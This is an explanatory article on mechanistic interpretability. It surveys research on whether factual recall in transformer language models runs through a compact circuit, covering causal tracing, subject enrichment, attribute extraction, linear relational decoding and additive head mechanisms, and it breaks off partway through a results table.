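# Whether factual recall across many facts has a compact circuit

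## What factual recall is, and what would count as a compact circuit

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a prompt with a fact that the prompt does not contain. A model that continues "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" must have stored the link between the two in its weights during training. Such a fact has three parts: a subject (Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy). Large models complete prompts like this for a great many subjects.

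Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. For several behaviours other than factual recall, they have found a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce the behaviour, and have worked out roughly what each piece does. They disagree about whether recall has a similar circuit, one small mechanism behind thousands of facts, and some of that disagreement is about what counts as "small" rather than how the networks work.

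### One prompt through a transformer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to an 18-layer model at the AI company Anthropic, and it answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. The model is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and transformers all get from prompt to answer in much the same way.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fetches a vector for each token from a table. From then on every token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, in two stages (leaving out some rescaling):

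x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention stage consists of several attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the current position's stream. At the token "Jordan", the model can therefore have combined "Jordan" with "Michael", but anything it adds there about Michael Jordan cannot depend on the relation "plays the sport of", which comes later in the prompt.

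The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron u has a vector of input weights k_u and a vector of output weights v_u:

MLP(x) = Σ_u g(x · k_u) v_u

Here g is a nonlinear function that returns roughly zero for negative inputs. A neuron therefore behaves like a memory entry that adds v_u to the stream when the stream matches the pattern k_u. Many recent models add a gate to this formula, as noted in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but a neuron can still be read as a memory entry.

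At the last position, the token "of", the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities. To recall the fact correctly, the model's computation between the name and this last step must make the logit for "basketball" higher than those for "football" and "baseball".

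Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths by which the model reaches the answer "basketball". One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general. The other starts at the name and raises the logit of basketball in particular. Suppressing either path changed the answer considerably but affected the other path less, so the two run mostly in parallel. These paths are easy to diagram, but the processing at the token "Jordan" is harder to diagram because a complex set of mechanisms seemed to contribute the information about the man.

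### Four tools

Ablation removes a component's output and measures what the model can no longer do. Setting the output to zero is crude because later layers may depend on its usual level. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead replaces the output with its average over similar prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts, such as which name appears, while keeping what they share, such as the fact that it is a name.

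Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on "Michael Jordan" and on "Babe Ruth", then repeats the Ruth run with one activation taken from the Jordan run. If the answer moves from baseball towards basketball, that activation carries enough information to change the answer. Patching the Ruth activation into the Jordan run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the basketball answer. Causal tracing, the best-known variant in work on facts, corrupts the subject with random noise instead of swapping the name.

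A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as an athlete's sport, from the residual stream. If it succeeds on athletes outside its training data, the residual stream contains the property in an easily readable form. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) caution that a probe's success, whatever the property, does not show that the model uses that property.

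The final vector is a sum of component outputs, so direct logit attribution can measure each component's own contribution to the "basketball" logit. It multiplies the component's output at the last position by the unembedding column for "basketball". This leaves out indirect effects. When an MLP layer writes "basketball" into the stream at "Jordan", the method does not count that output, because a head still has to carry the information to the end of the prompt.

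These tools can disagree without any of them being wrong. Ablation results can also be ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally did a task, some heads that had done little before took it over. A small drop in performance after an ablation can therefore mean either that the component was idle or that another component replaced it.

### Superposition

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "plays basketball") than it has neurons or dimensions.

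A flat sheet of paper has room for two arrows at right angles, and measuring along one picks up nothing of the other. If five arrows instead run from the centre to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so measuring along one also picks up about 31% of a neighbour's value. This is called interference. The two arrows on the far side contribute negative amounts, which a nonlinear function can cut off. A threshold can also remove the 31%, provided the neighbours are seldom active at the same time.

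Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks that learned this arrangement on their own. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon. Large models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so they have far more room for this sort of packing.

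Whether packed information is readable depends on the decoder. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze two features stored in a single dimension. When the features are rare enough, a nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the next layer easily recovers. Shi and colleagues also warn against inferring superposition solely from neurons that respond to several features, since orthogonal features produce the same pattern when they are not aligned with individual neurons.

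### What a circuit is, and why templates matter

A transformer is a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that is enough to produce a given behaviour. "Enough" needs a number, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common one:

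faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, G is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

The standard example of a compact circuit is one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its algorithm fits in a sentence: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit's relative size depends on what is counted. It includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The analysis leaves out the MLP layers, although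 the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first are removed.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with interchangeable names, places and objects, and most known circuits come from prompts like these. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, lists practical advantages, including a single-token answer that is easy to score and a prompt that varies along controlled dimensions. Patching also works best on two prompts that differ in one respect, because the swapped activation isolates that difference only if everything else matches.

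The drawback is that a circuit can be assumed to work only for its own template until someone shows otherwise. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts within four standard tasks, none of them factual recall. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other's prompts; in 86 pairs the transfer succeeded in one direction only, and in 7 it failed in both. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a complete circuit for a task may even be unattainable, since different templates trigger different circuits and the number of possible templates is unlimited.

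Circuits with different parts can still implement the same mechanism, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, changing only how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in their edges, yet they worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' results, because their copying task transferred in all nine of its pairs and the failures came from tasks where the variants changed more than the vocabulary.

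Averaging over many prompts can also hide differences between mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and the usual method returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit found for each task alone did badly on the other. A single circuit found by averaging over a thousand facts may therefore be one mechanism or several combined.

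### Why facts are a hard case

Once training finds the rule for "Mary and John", that rule covers any pair of names, including pairs the model has never seen. Facts don't generalize this way. Learning that Michael Jordan plays basketball doesn't help a model predict what Babe Ruth plays, and a model that has stored both facts still has every other athlete to store. A name may hint at a country and so at a sport, but the hint is weak. There is always another fact that would improve the model's predictions a little, so training favors packing more of them into the same weights. Superposition causes little interference here because a given position usually holds one name at a time, so facts about different people are rarely active together.

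Suppose a neuron receives the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and fires when its weighted input is above zero. Its inputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, add up to the same total as its inputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because both totals contain the same four names. If it fires for both players, it must also fire for at least one of the recombined names. Ameisen and colleagues derive this constraint for features that add numbers, and it also applies to names. To recognize the players without also responding to the recombined names, a model needs more neurons or more than one step.

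### Three senses of "compact"

The claim that recall has a compact circuit can mean three things. The first is that recalling one fact takes few components, so a researcher could ablate nearly all the others and the model would still output "basketball" for Jordan. The second is that the same components serve many facts. The third is that what the components compute has a description much shorter than a list of the facts.

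A phone book for a city of a million people is compact in one of these senses but not in another. Finding one person's number takes one line on one page, so each fact needs few components. Whether the same components serve many facts depends on whether we count the whole book as a component, which everyone shares, or a single line, which serves one person. The book has no short description, because names do not predict numbers and a million seven-digit numbers take about seven million digits to write down. "Find the surname and read across" is short, but it only describes how to use the book and leaves out its contents.

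Now suppose the printer splits the phone book into seven volumes, with everyone's first digit in volume one, the second digit in volume two, and so on. Each lookup now needs all seven volumes, so it uses more components than before, but the same seven serve the whole city and their total contents are no shorter. By contrast, if each room's extension in a hotel is the room number plus 4,000, the directory fits in one line, even if the manager employs a hundred clerks to do the addition.

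The same confusion can easily arise with a transformer, where a "component" may be an MLP layer with thousands of neurons or a single neuron. Finding that recall of a fact depends on a handful of layers still leaves thousands of neurons that could be involved.

There are four views of how factual recall works. The first is that a single three-step procedure serves all facts: early layers add the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject's last token, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the attribute that fits. The second is that recall combines several mechanisms, each too weak to determine the answer alone, whose contributions add up in the logits. The third, which comes mainly from a study of 1,500 athletes, is that the lookup from name to attributes is spread over many neurons in several layers and has no description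 shorter than the table it implements. The fourth, which comes from theory, is that facts are stored in an associative memory, a set of weights that returns a stored value when given its key and that can be constructed explicitly.

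## The view that one three-step procedure serves all facts

The idea that recall follows a general procedure grew out of attempts to find individual facts inside language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal activations that determine whether a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters.

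### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all its activations and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
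3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one token position and one layer the researcher overwrites the noisy activation with the saved clean one. The later layers compute from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it wins back:

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where a clean activation helps most.

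Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. The last position of the prompt also mattered in the final layers, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. At the subject's last token, most of the effect came from the MLP layers. Restoring MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output.

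Meng and colleagues then restored a clean vector in a low layer while holding the MLP outputs above it at their corrupted values, and the restoration lost its effect. This did not happen when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. The later MLP layers therefore have to transform the clean copy of the name before it helps.

From this, they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output remembered properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum of these outputs to the last position. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. They then changed single facts by editing one such layer, although other researchers have since changed facts by editing layers that tracing does not identify.

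Each trace covers one fact. The clean vector that restores "Seattle" carries information about the Space Needle and would not help the model recall the Colosseum's country. Averaging a thousand traces shows that the useful vectors tend to be at the same position and in similar layers, but the neurons that write them could be completely different for each fact. Restoring one activation at a time can also miss components that matter only together. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to combinations of attention heads and MLP layers.

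### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Causal tracing shows where a model stores information, but showing that recall follows a general procedure also requires an account of how that information moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave one in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which is still the strongest case that a single procedure serves all facts. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, on prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements built by Meng and colleagues. They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple".

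The last position can receive information about Beats Music only through attention. Geva and colleagues blocked this information with a technique they call attention knockout, which sets the attention scores for chosen positions to minus infinity. This makes the heads' weights on those positions zero, so the last position receives nothing from them in that layer. They did this over a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise reach the last position through the next.

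Blocking the last position's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject came at the start of the sentence or later. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because both models rely heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When the last position could still attend to that token, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%.

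*Relation Before Entity* (2026) later found the same order more widely, across four architectures and eight families of prompts, some factual and others about word forms or symbols. In all of them, information about the relation at the last position began to control the output in the middle layers, while the choice of a particular answer came in later layers.

Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains by the time the last position reads it. They multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final vector, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana" at layer 22 of GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". To measure this across subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removed common words, and calculated the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in the remaining text, which they call the attributes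 rate. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to almost 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer has acted, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

The attributes rate is a loose measure, since a word like "career" can count as an attribute of Joe Montana just because it occurs in text about him. But when Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten consecutive early layers, the rate in a later layer of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This is the evidence that early MLP layers perform subject enrichment, and it places part of the recall process earlier than Meng and colleagues had. How many of those layers a given fact needs is a separate question, and *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*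 (2026) finds that a model can enrich a subject through several alternative sets of layers.

The remaining step is attribute extraction. Geva and colleagues projected each layer's attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final answer. At least one event occurred for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. The same test on MLP outputs gave 31.3% and 41%. Extraction by attention depended on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the rest.

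Just before an extraction event, the attribute's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The attention output moved it to first place, so the heads do more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues also tested whether the heads could extract the answer from the bare name, without enrichment. They gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, before enrichment had finished, and this cut the extraction rate by up to 50%. Patching early vectors at the other positions reduced the rate less, so the words of the relation seem to be ready for use almost from the start.

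About a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts had no attention extraction event. These prompts may still follow the same procedure, because an answer can rank first in the final sum without ranking first in any single layer's output. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several types of head whose contributions add up in this way. Heads also store facts, which is a bigger complication. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose fixed weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their weights held hundreds of such pairs. Facts are therefore not stored only in the MLP layers and read only by attention, and for a subject like "iPod Classic" part of the answer may come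 directly from the name.

### Is extraction a linear map?

The model has to turn a vector in which the answer ranks about thousandth into one where it ranks first. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that a very simple operation comes close to doing this for some relations.

Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model decodes its answer. The model gets from s to o by a long nonlinear computation, F. For a given relation, Hernandez and colleagues approximate it by

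o ≈ β W s + b

where W is a matrix, b is a vector and β is a single number. Each relation has its own W and b, so "plays the instrument" has one pair and "has the capital" another. Within a relation, the same pair has to work for every subject.

They estimated W without training anything. For a known example, such as Miles Davis playing the trumpet, the Jacobian J of F is the matrix that records how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. It is the vector equivalent of a tangent's slope. W is the average of J over eight such examples, and b is the average of F(s) − J s, which corresponds to the tangent's intercept. For each example, they put the other seven in the prompt to make the relation clear. W underestimated the size of the changes, so they scaled it up by a factor β, fixed once per model. Averaging is justified only if F is nearly linear across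 the subjects, so the map has to be tested on new ones.

They tested the map on 47 relations, of which 26 were factual and the rest concerned common sense, language or social bias. Most results are for GPT-J, and they scored only facts that the model itself recalled, 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. They also use the term faithfulness for their measure, which is how often the map's top token matches the model's. In 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects. It did much worse when applied to the embedding of the name instead of the vector from a later layer, which fits the claim that enrichment has to come first.

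The map also predicts the effect of an intervention. Hernandez and colleagues inverted W to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", and then made the change. Edits tended to work better for relations where the map was more faithful, with a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers tuned the method for editing.

The map failed badly for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly in one layer, and that the model therefore decodes them in several steps.

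These failures undermine the claim that extraction is the same kind of computation every time. They do not refute the weaker claim that recall follows three steps, since a model could still enrich the company's name, pass along the relation and extract the executive in that order. In that case, "attention heads extract the attribute" would cover both a nearly linear readout for musical instruments and, for chief executives, a computation that nobody has yet described.

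Some of the failures may come from the method. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation crude. Using a different probe, they find that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes trained with many more examples per relation could predict the answer's output embedding, which Hernandez and colleagues had not found to be linearly encoded. On a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first, the probes scored from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. These results show more linear structure than the Jacobian did, though the model may not use it.

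According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), linear maps are strongest for relations whose subjects and attributes often appear together in the pretraining text. This suggests that relations differ partly in how well the model has learned to associate the subject with the attribute.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, and found the same spread. The map's answer matched the model's 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then put each subject into the neutral prompt "... is known for", which leaves out the relation, and used Jacobians from that prompt to see how highly the answer ranked when decoded from the subject's vector. This rank predicted which of 28 relations would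 have faithful maps, with a correlation of 0.74, and of 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. On this account, fathers are hard to decode linearly because enrichment, which comes before extraction, doesn't make them prominent.

The evidence is only a correlation, and some of the high scores mean little because both studies compare only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 subjects. A map can produce that token without using any information about the person.

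Rohweder and colleagues also swapped the parts of the formula between relations. They combined b from the map for capitals with W s from the map for largest cities, and tested the mixture on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. It named 12 capitals correctly, as many as the unmixed map for capitals. A similar swap between an athlete's sport and position gave 21 correct answers out of 24 for each. In these cases b seems to specify the relation, while W seems largely interchangeable between the two relations. Sharing W would make the readout more compact than using a separate matrix for every relation, but they tested the swap on only four relations, and even the unmixed map for capitals missed 10 of the 22 countries.

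### Other models, other routes

Most of the evidence for the three steps comes from two GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) therefore compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. Their DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning that DeepSeek further trained existing Qwen or LLaMA models on the outputs of a larger model.

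Choe and colleagues first repeated causal tracing at the subject's last token. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers had the large effects, as Meng and colleagues would expect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects. But a second test suggested the opposite. Choe and colleagues restored a clean activation while keeping either the attention output or the MLP output corrupted in the layers where effects were most concentrated. If restoring the activation then fails to recover the correct answer, the information must have passed through the output they kept corrupted.

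| Model | Where tracing found large early effects | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test the MLP layers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. So they used a version of Geva and colleagues' ablation, setting outputs to zero over five layers and counting how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially reduced this count in Qwen, and they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention.

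The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. Early attention also combines the parts of a name at its last token, and without it the MLP layers may have no complete name to look up. Ablating early attention would then greatly impair recall even if the attention layers stored no facts. Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, which have no parts to combine, and early attention still had stronger effects in Qwen than in GPT models. So combining the parts of names can't be the whole explanation, but what the attention layers contribute remains unclear.

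The difference doesn't divide neatly by model family either. LLaMA-3.2-3B resembled a GPT model under causal tracing and a Qwen model under ablation, and one of the distilled models gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP sizes, numbers of heads, attention types and vocabularies, but none of these explained the pattern. Their tests raise doubts about which part of the early layers does the enrichment, more than about whether enrichment takes place.

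Other studies question how separate the steps are. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent various countries are in, and tracked the signals identifying the country and the continent at the end of the question. The country signal was readable from the first of the model's 36 layers onward, but deleting it did not measurably weaken the answer until layer 28. By then the continent signal already favoured the right answer in 97% of questions, up from 70% at layer 21. Wei and colleagues describe the stages as overlapping, rather than each finishing before the next begins. In a related test with two countries per question, Gemma showed a partial overlap in its middle layers, and Llama had no sustained range of layers where the request signal affected the answer.

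The lookup may also come after the transfer. According to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), some heads in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 carry the topic, such as the name of a country, to the last position, and later layers then get from the country to the answer. In Geva and colleagues' account, the attribute is already available at the subject before the transfer. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could do both and add the results.

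Two routes operate at once when the answer depends on a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines prompts that specify a year, such as questions about who held an office at that time. In four open models, one route ran through the subject: the year changed the subject's vector, and attention heads read the result. On the other route, the last position picked up the year directly, and MLP layers there shifted the output towards the right answer. The models used both routes on most prompts, and the routes' contributions added up. The MLP layers at the last position therefore help select the answer, which the three-step account attributes mainly to attention.

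Prompts in other languages also add steps. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) compares 10 languages and finds the familiar flow from the subject and extraction phase, but late MLP layers take part in the extraction. In GPT-style models, information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the output language does. In mT5, which has a separate encoder, the two arrive at similar layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) argues that models retrieve facts in an English-centred representation and switch to the target language only near the end, so a model can recall a fact but fail to translate it.

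The broad layout extends beyond transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) studies a recurrent architecture without attention heads and reports strong causal effects at the subject's last token in middle layers and at the end of the prompt in later ones. Mamba therefore shares the order and positions with transformers, but it must use something other than attention to move the information.

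### How compact the procedure is

The three-step view's claim that the same components serve many facts is best supported when "component" means something as large as an MLP or attention layer. Within GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, over a thousand facts with different subjects and relations depended on similar layers at the same positions. These results are averages, though, and don't show that any two facts share neurons.

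These results also do not show that one fact needs few components. The extraction events in GPT-2 XL were fairly concentrated, at about two attention layers per prompt on average. But to test enrichment, Geva and colleagues ablated ten MLP layers together. Those layers contain 64,000 neurons, and the ablation does not show how many of them a single name requires.

The procedure can be described in one sentence, and so can the form of the readout for about half the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tried. But both descriptions take the enriched subject as given. They explain how to look up a fact, while the facts themselves are in the early layers, where the model turns "Michael Jordan" into a vector from which it can read "basketball".

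## The view that recall is a sum of several partial mechanisms

Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the open model Pythia-2.8B ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Rome is not a country, and Albania has no particular connection with the Colosseum. If attention heads extracted only the attribute that fits both the subject and the relation, neither word should rank so high. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda argue that this ranking arises because some components raise the logits of many things connected with the Colosseum, while others raise the logits of many countries. "Italy" ranks first because it belongs to both groups.

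They accept that early layers enrich the subject with its attributes. But most of the components they examined do not select the attribute that the relation specifies, so they disagree with Geva and colleagues' three-step account about extraction.

### What counts as additive

Chughtai and colleagues define two sets of possible outputs. S contains the subject's attributes under any relation, and R contains the answers to the relation for any subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", S includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA", R includes "tennis", "golf" and "football", and "basketball" is in both.

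They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components each raise the logit of the right answer, directly and independently of one another. They measure this logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
2. The components differ in which other tokens they raise.
3. The outputs reinforce one another on the right answer, which need not be the top token of any single component.

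The logits in this table are invented to illustrate the idea.

| Token | Update from "Colosseum" | Update from "country of" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Rome | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| ancient | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Spain | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| France | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Colosseum update alone favours Rome, and the country update alone favours Spain and France. If these five tokens were the whole vocabulary, Italy would have a probability of 30% from the Colosseum update, 22% from the country update and 68% from their sum. Doubling both updates would raise the 68% to 93%. Raising the scores of wrong answers therefore does little harm, provided the right answer ends up well ahead. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this as one reason training might favour additive solutions. They also suggest that a model can add up several shallow circuits in fewer consecutive steps than a single,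 more selective circuit would need.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorize the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Or it could add the outputs of two circuits, neither of which can recognize a multiple of 6 alone. One circuit gives "true" a point when the number is even, the other gives it a point when the number is divisible by 3, and "false" always gets 1.5 points. For 12, "true" wins by 2 to 1.5, and for 8 it loses by 1 to 1.5.

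Evidence for this view has to show that the parts of the sum have different functions and that none is sufficient alone. Showing that there is a sum is not enough, because a transformer's final vector is always a sum of component outputs.

### Four partial mechanisms

Direct logit attribution does not show which words in the prompt a head's contribution came from. Chughtai and colleagues extended it to do this. A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its contribution to the logit of an attribute a is also a sum:

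contribution to a = Σ_k α_k (x_k W) · u_a

Here α_k is the head's attention weight on position k, x_k is the residual stream at that position, W is the head's fixed matrix, and u_a is the unembedding column for a (leaving out some rescaling). The subject's share is the sum of the terms for the subject's tokens, and the relation's share is the sum of the terms for the relation's tokens.

They averaged these shares over all prompts with the same relation and classified each head by the ratio of the two averages. A head is a subject head for that relation if the subject's share of the right answer's logit is more than 10 times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's share is more than 10 times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the boundary of the mixed group is especially fuzzy.

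**Subject heads** read attributes from the enriched name. To find which attributes each head reads, Chughtai and colleagues multiplied the subject's vector by the head's matrix and listed the tokens the result raised most. For Michael Jordan, head 17 in layer 22 gave "basketball" and "NBA". Head 20 in layer 16 gave "basketball" for Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer.

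Subject heads mostly extract the same attributes even when the relation is about something else. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still extracts "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It does little harm because nothing else in the prompt supports "basketball" as the answer. Heads can also misfire in odder ways. One that usually extracts countries promoted "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan. A few heads did respond to the relation, all of them involving attributes related to countries. One, for example, attended more to the subject when the requested attribute was a country or city.

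**Relation heads** attend to the words of the relation and make many possible answers more likely, without favouring the right one. The most important relation head for "plays the sport of" boosted "tennis" and "football", but also "ballet" and "violin", which a person can dance or play. To test whether these heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the top five from a prompt about one athlete into a prompt about another. On average, this did not hurt performance. For prompts about countries, performance dropped slightly on one of two measures.

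**Mixed heads** use the subject and the relation at the same time. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one such head, head 15 in layer 22, added 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from his name, more than it added to any other token. From the relation, it added the most to "games", at 1.08, and 1.03 to "basketball". In the head's total, "basketball" was ahead by 1.43 to 1.35.

The split shows which words a head reads from but not where the information originated, since earlier heads may already have copied facts about the subject onto the words of the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the subject, the rank of "Italy" for the Colosseum in one mixed head's contribution from the relation fell from first to 78th. For some other heads and prompts, the ranking hardly changed.

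**MLP layers** at the last position also raise the logits of many possible answers to the relation. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, their summed output favoured "Niger" and "Georgia" and did not particularly favour France. These are only the layers' direct effects on the logits. For some relations, they also had indirect effects that depended on the subject, and the paper does not explain these.

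### How much each mechanism matters

Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit.

Chughtai and colleagues also ablated each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits while letting later components use its output. Without that output, other components might compensate for the missing head. The table shows how much the loss (the negative log probability of the right answer) rose for four of the relations.

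| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
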